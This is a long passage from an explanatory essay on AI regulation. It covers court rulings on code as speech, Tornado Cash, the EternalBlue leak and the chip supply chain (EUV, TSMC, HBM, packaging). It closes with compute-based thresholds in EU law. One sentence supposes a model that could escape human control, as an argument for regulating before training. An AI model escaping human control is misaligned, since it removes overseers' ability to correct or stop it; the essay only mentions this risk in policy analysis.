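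A trial judge ruled against Junger. On 4 April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back so that the trial court could consider the relaxed export rules, which it did not strike down, and said that national security could sometimes outweigh the freedom to publish code. A third challenger, Philip Karn, had obtained permission to export a book on cryptography but not a disk containing the code printed in it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, described the courts as split across the three cases.

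#### What the controls achieved

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they notified the government. It also let companies export most retail products after a single technical review. The government had been under pressure from the courts and from software companies that were losing foreign customers to rivals with stronger encryption.

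Even after PGP spread abroad, the export controls weakened the encryption of very many ordinary users, though they didn't stop a determined foreign spy. Netscape, for example, sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and offered foreigners a version limited to 40 bits. Anyone abroad who cared enough could find something better, but most people used what came with the browser. The controls also caused damage long afterwards. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak "export-grade" encryption left in their software.

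### What the courts protected

The Ninth Circuit's opinion no longer has legal force, but its reasoning is still the fullest account of why a government might not be able to license code. The judges compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations, because programmers use it to explain a method precisely to other people. The government argued that code can also control a computer, but the judges rejected the idea that this makes code lose all protection.

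They objected to the method of control, a *prior restraint*, which stops people from publishing before a court has found anything unlawful. American law allows such a restraint only if it is brief, courts can review it quickly, and the censor carries the burden of proof. Under the encryption rules, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused could not challenge the decision in court.

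The judges called their holding narrow and said that much software surely isn't expressive. They also distinguished the rules from laws of general application, such as building permit requirements, which a newspaper must follow when it builds a printing plant. This leaves lawmakers considerable room to regulate. A rule about building data centres, for instance, is much further from restricting speech than a rule about publishing a training program.

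After Junger's case, another appeals court showed how a government could restrict code while treating it as speech. In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen helped write DeCSS, a short program that defeats the encryption on film DVDs. Eric Corley's hacker magazine *2600* posted it online, and eight film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans supplying tools made mainly to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. The Second Circuit ruled for the studios in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* in November 2001.

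The court accepted that DeCSS was speech, since a programmer could learn from reading it. But it distinguished code from a recipe, which achieves nothing until a person reads it, decides to follow it and cooks. A program can act after a single click, and the internet can spread the results everywhere. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan engraved on it. A government may ban the sale of such keys because they open locks, even though the ban also stops people from distributing the slogan.

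The distinction determined which legal test applied. American courts generally allow a law aimed at the message only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. For a law aimed at something else, which restricts speech only incidentally, the government has to show three things:

- it has a substantial interest in the rule;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
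- the rule doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

The ban on posting DeCSS passed this easier test because the studios objected to what the program did to DVDs rather than to what readers might learn from it. The ban also covered knowingly linking to other sites that carried the program. The trial judge had issued the injunction even while acknowledging that people could still find DeCSS all over the internet.

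The same court had already let regulators require the sellers of a currency-trading program to register as advisers. The sellers had told customers to follow its signals mechanically, so the court thought the signals were not informing anyone's judgement.

A rule about what software does can still discourage legitimate speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes two cases that worried critics. Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated a lock on digital music, faced a threat of legal action if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges.

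These rulings suggest that a law requiring a licence to publish AI research or training code would be vulnerable in American courts, especially if officials could refuse the licence as they pleased. A law requiring a company to test a model before selling access to it would probably be safer, because it would regulate what the product does. Model weights fall somewhere in between, since the rulings rely heavily on the fact that people read source code, and nobody can read a billion weights that way. Other countries have their own protections for speech, so a ruling that the First Amendment forbids an AI law wouldn't rule out the same law elsewhere.

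### Acting on people and companies

Barlow's declaration conceded to governments that internet users would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". The people who write, sell and host software live in some country, and they usually have bank accounts and offices in one too.

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu built much of their book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) on this point. One of their main examples is from 2000, when a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbade. Yahoo said this was technically impossible because it couldn't tell which users were French. Experts told the court that the company could identify about 70% of French users by their internet addresses, and about 90% if it also asked users their nationality. Yahoo had a French subsidiary that a court could fine. In January 2001 the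 company banned the items from its auctions altogether.

The court did not require perfection, and Goldsmith and Wu argue that governments rarely do. A rule works if it makes breaking it expensive or inconvenient enough that most people don't bother. Copyright, Barlow's best example, fits this fairly well. American recorded-music revenue fell by about half between 1999 and 2014, so copying did great damage, and pirated songs are still easy to find. Yet most listeners now use licensed services, which pay the owners and are more convenient than searching for free copies.

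Lawrence Lessig, also a law professor, gave a more general theory in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He described four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", the way people have built the world. Online, the architecture is code. Fear of a lawsuit, the disapproval of friends, a low rental price and a digital lock may each keep someone from copying a film. A government can use law to influence the other three constraints. In 1994, for example, Congress required American telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a warrant could tap them.

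Lessig therefore considered it a mistake to ask whether the internet is by nature impossible to regulate, because people designed it and can redesign it. He saw this as a danger as much as an opportunity, since companies and governments could build in controls that nobody had voted for. His theory fits Doctorow's fears about locked computers and a regulator's hopes equally well.

In practice, governments can choose among several kinds of people and firms:

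| Who must comply | What a government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Ban tools made mainly for an unlawful purpose | The 1998 copyright law, against DeCSS |
| Sellers | Require approval before sale | Software in medical devices |
| Hosts | Make them liable unless they remove unlawful files | Copyright notices to websites |
| Payment firms | Cut off the seller's income | Card companies' 2005 agreement to stop serving online cigarette sellers |
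| Users | Punish harmful acts | Convictions for breaking into computers |

#### Aircraft and medical software

Aircraft software is probably the most strictly regulated code in civilian life. The American and European authorities accept a standard called DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by what could happen if it failed. The developer has to meet 71 objectives for documentation, review and testing if a failure could destroy the aircraft, and none if a failure would have no effect on safety.

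At the strictest level, engineers must show that each condition in every decision the program makes can change the outcome on its own. This is demanding, but developers can do it. A decision with 10 yes-or-no conditions takes at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

Regulators can enforce the rules on aircraft software without controlling all code. A hobbyist can write an autopilot for a flight simulator without permission, and could copy Boeing's if he obtained it. The rules are enforceable because an airline can't legally carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, and airliners are large, few and easy to find. But regulators can still do their job badly. The American authorities certified the Boeing 737 MAX with flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.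 Regulators around the world had failed to understand the software, but they then had no difficulty grounding the whole fleet, in the United States for 20 months.

Medical software shows that legislators can regulate some programs without a clear line between every kind of program. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is a medical device mostly by what its maker intends it to do. A program that measures shapes in photographs is ordinary software. If a company sells the same program to detect tumours in scans, it becomes a medical device, and the company usually needs the FDA's permission. The agency has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI this way. It hasn't needed a general definition that separates AI from other software, such as spreadsheets, because it regulates only products sold for medical purposes.

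Regulation by intended use covers a hospital's diagnostic system much better than the general-purpose model underneath it, because the model's developer sells it for no particular purpose. A person can ask a chatbot about a lump they've found even if the company tells users not to.

#### Malware

Governments can use criminal law when software has no legitimate seller to regulate. The United States has punished computer intrusion since the 1980s, and a treaty that opened for signature in Budapest in 2001 commits its members to criminalize supplying hacking tools intended for crimes. In 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, disabled thousands of computers. He became the first person convicted by a jury under the main American computer crime law and received probation and a fine.

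These laws haven't eliminated malware. Anyone can find old viruses online, and many criminal groups work from countries that won't extradite them. But the laws let police arrest people, seize servers and recover money, and they give legitimate firms good reason to stay out of the business. Intent also matters, because security researchers write and share the same kinds of tools to test defences. A law against every copy would take those tools away from the people who repair the damage.

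### Tornado Cash

Each of these methods depends on finding someone who controls the software or profits from it. Tornado Cash was a test case because its developers tried to give up control altogether.

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It consists mainly of *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain and run by thousands of computers around the world. A user deposits a standard amount, such as one ether, together with a scrambled version of a secret number. Later he uses a new account to prove that he knows one of the secrets without revealing which, and the contract pays him. If 1,000 people have deposited the same amount, an observer has about one chance in 1,000 of guessing which deposit was his. Some users want financial privacy, but thieves can also use the service to hide the source of stolen funds.

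Tornado Cash's developers made many of its contracts immutable, so that nobody, including themselves, could alter them or switch them off. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, the first sanctions against a decentralized finance protocol (Volkman, Cieplak and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash*, 2024). The Treasury accused North Korean hackers of laundering more than $455 million through the service. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with Tornado Cash, and the Treasury's list included the project's website and some wallet addresses (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024).

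The companies around the software responded at once. GitHub, where developers store and share code, removed the project's pages, and the issuer of a popular digital dollar froze funds at the listed addresses. The contracts kept running, and people who knew how could still use them directly.

#### The ruling on the sanctions

Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions and lost at first, but on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the president block foreign "property". According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, the court gave that word its ordinary meaning, something a person can own. The court held that nobody could own the immutable contracts, because nobody could control them or keep other people from using them.

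The court was interpreting a statute, which Congress could change to cover such contracts. It did not decide that code is free speech or that governments can't regulate it. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many groups running decentralized services keep some control over them, so the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to those services. According to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, the ruling left the government's power to prosecute people largely intact. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month a judge barred it from enforcing them again.

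#### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors used that power against Roman Storm, one of the founders. They argued that he and his partners ran the website most customers used to reach the contracts, made money from the service and knew that criminals were using it. Storm's lawyers replied that he had written privacy software and couldn't control what strangers did with it.

On 6 August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could seek to retry him on those. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new licensing charges of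 this kind over truly decentralized software that never takes custody of users' money. In the Netherlands, a court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed.

The case supports both sides. Because the developers made the contracts immutable, the contracts can't be sanctioned under existing law, and no court can make them stop running. But prosecutors can still charge the developers, so anyone considering a similar project now has to weigh the risk of prison. Whether that is good depends on how many of the people it deters would have written something harmless.

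### When one copy is enough

The second premise of the all-code argument, that people can write software on any computer and copy it anywhere, is nearly true. But to show that a government has to control every copy, the argument must also assume that one uncontrolled copy would defeat the purpose of the law. That assumption is false for most software law. A pirated copy of a film costs the studio one sale at most, and a stolen copy of an autopilot endangers nobody until somebody puts it in an aircraft.

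An invented example shows when the missing premise becomes true. Suppose that 10,000 people have a dangerous program and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. People will misuse it about 100 times a year. Now suppose that a law leaves only 100 people with the program. The expected number of misuses falls to one, so if the program is for credit-card fraud, the law is a triumph. But if one misuse could kill a million people, the figure that matters is the chance of at least one, which is

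1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even after the law removes 99% of the copies, a disaster within the year is still more likely than not. With only ten copies left, the chance is nearly 10%.

Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. The US National Security Agency wrote EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Windows. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. The next month, attackers used it in WannaCry, which disabled more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. In June it helped to spread NotPetya, which the White House later blamed for about $10 billion of damage. American prosecutors eventually charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but the charges could not undo the damage or recall the published program. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw a month before the leak, so many users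 could have protected themselves, and the existence of a defence may matter as much as the number of copies.

Most of the AI harms people now worry about, such as fraud, unfair lending and unsafe products, resemble the credit-card example. Governments can reduce them by regulating companies and punishing offenders, even if some copies escape. The all-code argument is much stronger for a model that could help a small group cause a pandemic, or that could escape human control. Punishing misuse of such a model would come too late, as would removing its weights from a website after people had downloaded them. A government would have to act before the developer trained the model, or while the developer still held the only copy. That is difficult, but it involves watching a few companies with very large computers rather than everyone who owns a laptop.

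## The chips, factories and power that frontier training needs

The main response to the claim that regulating AI means controlling all code is that training a frontier model also takes a great deal of equipment. A developer has to run a very large number of specialised chips together for months, and only a few factories in the world can make those chips. If this is right, a government that wants to limit frontier training can watch the chips and the buildings that house them.

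### How much hardware one training run takes

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, gave it for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The imaginary model with 100 billion weights would take about an eightieth as much. Three short calculations turn the estimate into hardware:

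1. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years.
2. To finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs about 145,000 such chips.
3. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they draw about 200 megawatts together.

The speed is roughly what a developer gets from Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at 40% of its theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips lose most of the rest waiting for data and for one another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites 10.2 kilowatts for a standard machine with eight H100s. That is nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip leaves only about a tenth more for cooling and the network between machines. The calculation also assumes that nothing breaks down and the developer does all the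 work in one run at one site.

Newer chips reduce both totals. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a little over twice as fast at the same precision, so about 64,000 could do the job in 100 days. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 130 megawatts.

Sastry and colleagues describe a Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type used to train GPT-4, that probably had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Musk's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The 5 × 10²⁶ run would take about a fifth of that power for 100 days. If the whole site were filled with H100s and worked on nothing else, it could finish the run in about three weeks. The largest known run of 2025 is therefore well within reach of the biggest companies today.

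Frontier training is still far out of reach for a hobbyist. A fast gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 might sustain 6.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, so a training run would need nearly 900,000 of them for 100 days, even before allowing for the slow connections between homes. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought that training spread that widely was technically infeasible, though they knew of nothing that would make it permanently impossible.

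### Designing and making the chips

The 145,000 chips pass through several companies before anyone can train a model on them. Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPUs at more than 90%, but several of its customers now design their own chips. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's design team has secured more manufacturing capacity. Google designs chips called TPUs. Design is the easiest step for newcomers to enter because a new chip typically takes two or three years to design and the designer needs no factory. However, most newcomers use the same manufacturer as Nvidia.

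That manufacturer builds up each chip in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to draw the finest layers. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and the vapour gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer in a vacuum, using mirrors rather than lenses, because air and glass would absorb the light.

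Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It sold 17 of the standard type in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It shipped 44 in 2025 and expects to make about 65 in 2026. ASML planned to add 30% more capacity for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, according to its *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026* (2026). That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. By July, customers had booked nearly all the expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

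Chipmakers can also get more out of the machines they have by buying upgrades that ASML sells for older models. A new model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times on older machines, though much less efficiently. Chinese manufacturers have had to try this because they can't buy EUV machines.

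One manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), uses these machines to make most AI chips. It had 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% of a broader market in 2026, which also includes packaging firms and companies that make their own chips. Neither figure is specific to advanced chips, for which Sastry and colleagues cite a TSMC share of about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest.

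Adding chip capacity is slow. A factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, says TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, quoted by the trade site SemiWiki. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. They include a second Arizona factory, which should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, and a new one in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, due in the first half of 2028.

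Two companies could in principle take some of this work. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) says that Intel and Samsung both brought out chips made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, before TSMC did. But those chips were for laptops and phones, and making them doesn't show that either company could produce Nvidia's much larger processors in the same quantity. Musk is also planning a factory in Texas called Terafab, which has become an ASML customer. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing a partnership with Terafab, and that TSMC would have to run any factory they shared. Terafab may therefore end up adding to TSMC's capacity.

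### Memory, packaging and data centres

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so designers put *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) right beside it. HBM is a stack of thin memory chips with thousands of tiny vertical connections. The imaginary model's weights take up 200 gigabytes, and the hardware has to read all of them to produce one token for one user. The eight HBM stacks in a Blackwell package deliver about 8 terabytes a second, so each reading takes about 25 milliseconds. If a developer replaced HBM with ordinary server memory, which delivers about half a terabyte a second, each reading would take about 0.4 seconds, or 16 times as long.

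Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so market share can shift quickly among the three even though no new company has joined them.

Memory makers can add HBM fairly quickly by taking capacity from DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones, because the same production lines make both (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). This moves the shortage to other buyers without ending it. When SK Hynix had technical trouble with HBM4, the newest generation, it postponed mass production and switched capacity back to ordinary memory, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). TrendForce expected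 Nvidia to buy from all three suppliers because none could meet the needs of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, on its own, as I-Connect007's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* reports.

*Packaging* joins the processors to the memory. TSMC's main method, called CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring. The research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2027, and TSMC to package 85.8% of them, according to United Daily News's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*. In July, Wei called the company's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Chen found that capacity was still short in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging.

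Packaging is growing much faster than chipmaking, though. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. New equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Testing may also cause delays, since Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long to test as chips from the H100's generation.

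Packaging also has more alternatives. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor are expanding. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use Intel's rival method, EMIB, for some of its chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to follow a year later.

Finally, somebody has to install the chips in a data centre. Many companies can put up the building, usually in one to three years, though a determined one can be much quicker. In 2024 xAI said it had set up 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days. Getting electricity is often harder. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 typically started operating nearly five years after their developers requested a grid connection. xAI avoided some of the delay by bringing in gas turbines on trailers.

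| Step | Main suppliers in 2026 | Time to add capacity | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Two to three years for a new design | Several firms |
| EUV lithography | ASML | About 30% more machines a year | Older machines, less efficiently |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Three to five years for a new factory | Samsung, Intel |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Quicker on converted lines, years for a new factory | Ordinary memory, far slower |
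| Packaging | TSMC | Up to eight months for equipment | ASE, Amkor, Intel |
| Data centre | Many builders and cloud companies | Often one to three years, plus any wait for power | Other sites, power generated on site |

A few companies dominate most of these steps, but they are spread across the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A government can supervise its own companies directly, but for the rest it needs cooperation or a means of pressure.

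### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and his eighteen co-authors, who include OpenAI staff, academics and policy researchers, give the fullest account of why governments might prefer to regulate compute. They argue that it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by a concentrated supply chain. They also rate the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model itself, on the same properties:

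| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the physical differences behind them are easy to see.

Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of power. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, published aerial thermal images of xAI's Memphis site, which it had no right to inspect. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running. Aerial images would not reveal a stolen copy of a model's weights, which might be on a pocket-sized drive.

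Detection is limited partly because most large data centres contain general-purpose computers and look much like AI training centres from above. A state could also hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, at extra cost. Even an inspector who finds the right building can't tell from its power supply whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. That requires the owner's records or access to the machines.

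Chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds them can keep other people from using them. A cloud company can close a customer's account or, as a last resort, unplug the machine. Hackers may get in temporarily, but the owner can remove them once they are noticed. Nobody can withhold an algorithm once researchers have published it. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Secret data and model weights are somewhat easier to withhold, until somebody leaks them.

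Regulators can also quantify compute. They can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. From those figures they can work out whether a cluster could complete a given training run in a given time, as in the 145,000-chip example. They can tell little about what a model can do from the size of its weights file. Researchers' skill is even harder to measure, and a government that tried to control it would soon interfere with people's freedom to think and associate.

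The fourth property, a *concentrated supply chain*, makes the others easier to use because officials can start with a short list of companies. By contrast, anyone can write code or gather data. Trained frontier models also come from few suppliers, but only as long as those suppliers keep the weights to themselves.

The pessimist carneross doubts that states could police chip manufacturing and supply any better than they could police software. He may have a point about single chips, which fit in a suitcase. His doubt is much less convincing for EUV machines, because each is about the size of a bus and ASML sold only 17 standard models in a quarter.

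A government would not have to control all computers either. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Those figures are old, but the industry sold more than a trillion semiconductors in 2021, so even 26 million AI chips a year would be about one in 40,000 of that total.

The researchers don't claim that controlling compute is enough on its own. A small, specialised model might be dangerous in biology or war without needing a large cluster. Running a copy of a finished model takes relatively little hardware, so they expect counting chips to be a poor way to find small-scale users. They also warn that controlling compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

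### How far the comparison with uranium goes

The example of nuclear weapons suggests that governments can hold back a technology by controlling a scarce material, even after the science has spread. Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge, because it does the processing and isn't the material being processed, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Both facilities are expensive, and inspectors can measure their capacity and estimate how long an owner would need to reach a dangerous result.

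Chips look easier to control in one respect. Only one company makes EUV machines, which are used to produce advanced chips. By comparison, the researchers cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) regulated by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states.

Chips are harder to control than uranium in other respects. Uranium gives off radiation, which helps inspectors detect it at a border and identify it in a laboratory, while a crate of AI chips looks much like any other electronics. Weapons-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, so an unexplained stock of it is suspicious, but ten thousand AI chips might be training a dangerous model or might just as easily be recommending films or helping chemists search for drugs. States keep weapons-grade uranium at a few guarded sites, whereas chip companies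 sell to customers all over the world who each have a legitimate reason to want more.

Chips are also harder to limit than uranium because they keep improving. The 25 kilograms of uranium that inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb will still be roughly enough in 2050. But if a government had limited developers to 10,000 chips when they were using H100s, a developer who switched to Blackwell chips would have more than twice the computing power without breaking the rule. The government could instead limit operations per second, but more and more ordinary equipment would eventually reach that limit.

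The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that a developer has to train a model only once. Each further bomb takes more uranium, but anyone who gets a model's weights can skip the training altogether. Sastry and colleagues accept that the nuclear analogy has no obvious parallel to this. Controlling chips can therefore prevent or delay the building of a model, but it can't replace good security for the weights.

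They also point out that nuclear controls developed as a patchwork over decades, mostly in response to crises. The nuclear record gives reason to hope that governments can use a physical bottleneck to control a technology, but less reason to hope that they will do so quickly.

### What is scarce now and what has to stay scarce

In late 2026 nearly everything in the AI supply chain is in short supply. Much of the shortage comes from how fast demand has grown, so it does not by itself show that governments could control AI. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC expected in July to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. No company can double its factories that quickly, but most suppliers are now trying to catch up.

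Memory is the clearest case. Counterpoint Research reports that the DRAM market was nearly five times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. In 2023 the same three leading manufacturers cut production because prices had collapsed. Shortages in this industry have usually ended in a glut because manufacturers all expand at once when prices are high. ASML expects its sales of equipment to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026. The number of suppliers could also change. The Chinese company CXMT increased its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in a year, though it doesn't yet appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures.

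Packaging may catch up with demand first, if TSMC meets its target for 2027. The new chip factories follow in 2027 and 2028. ASML's chief executive says its leading customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. Those customers know what orders they have, but they are competing for a limited number of machines and have reason to sound confident. If spending on AI fell sharply, the shortage could end much sooner.

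Companies could soon find it harder to power their chips than to buy them. If the 26 million AI chips that DIGITIMES expects in 2027 each drew 1.4 kilowatts, they would need about 36 gigawatts, or between 7% and 8% of average American electricity demand. This is only a rough guide, because some of the chips draw less, some will replace older ones, and the load will be spread over many countries. Electricity is also scarce in a different way from EUV machines, since almost any country can generate more of it and better chips need less for the same calculation. A power shortage can delay a data centre or move it elsewhere, but it doesn't give any one company control over who may train.

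A single run needs only a small share of the total chip supply. If companies ship 26 million AI chips in 2027, the 145,000 needed for the run would be about two days' worth, even if the new chips are no faster than an H100. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on a general shortage to stop one rich developer.

To find large clusters, a regulator needs most chips to come from a few manufacturers that keep records of their sales, and frontier training to keep requiring a large number of chips. Both conditions could hold even when chips are cheap and plentiful.

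Shortages matter more if the aim is to deny chips to a particular developer. When every factory is full, a developer whom TSMC's customers refuse to supply has few other sources. That developer could buy from a less careful seller if chips were plentiful, or buy used chips from a company that has replaced them. Refusing to supply a developer therefore becomes less effective as more factories are built, unless governments also track resales.

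EUV lithography is probably the most durable point of concentration. Intel, Samsung and Terafab may take business from TSMC, but each buys its EUV machines from ASML. Developing the technology took several decades and billions of dollars. A rival with enough money and reason might do it faster now that ASML has shown it can be done, so this advantage isn't permanent either.

Control over new machines does not affect chips already in use, which companies commonly expect to last about five or six years. A government that started recording sales in 2027 would have to find the older chips or wait for them to wear out. If it started in 2030, after three more years of sales at the level forecast for 2027, it would have nearly 80 million more chips to find.

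## How rules on computing power would work

A law that applies above a certain amount of training compute doesn't have to define intelligence, and officials can apply it without reading most developers' code. Developers can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its number of weights by its number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the main threshold in European law. Developers know the number of weights and tokens before training starts, so they can tell in advance which rules will apply.

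An official can check the amount of computation a developer reports against what its hardware could have done. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A developer that rented that many chips for that long and reported a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would have to explain what the chips did the rest of the time. They may have been running failed experiments or answering customers' questions, so the gap is a reason to ask but doesn't prove a violation.

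The thresholds in current laws and proposals are far apart. The last column assumes H100s at the same speed:

| Training compute (FLOP) | What happens there | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---:|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts, in a draft international agreement | 3 |
| 10²³ | European law starts to treat a model as general-purpose | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | The draft agreement prohibits training | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | European law presumes "systemic risk" | 2,900 |
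| 10²⁶ | Californian and New York law apply | 29,000 |

### Thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act has two thresholds for computing power. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the lower one at 10²³ FLOP, up from 10²² in an earlier working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A model above that threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can produce language or turn text into images or video, and its developer has to document it and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

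Developers measure the computing power they use themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must explain how it made the estimate. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than its computing power suggests. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models with systemic risk.

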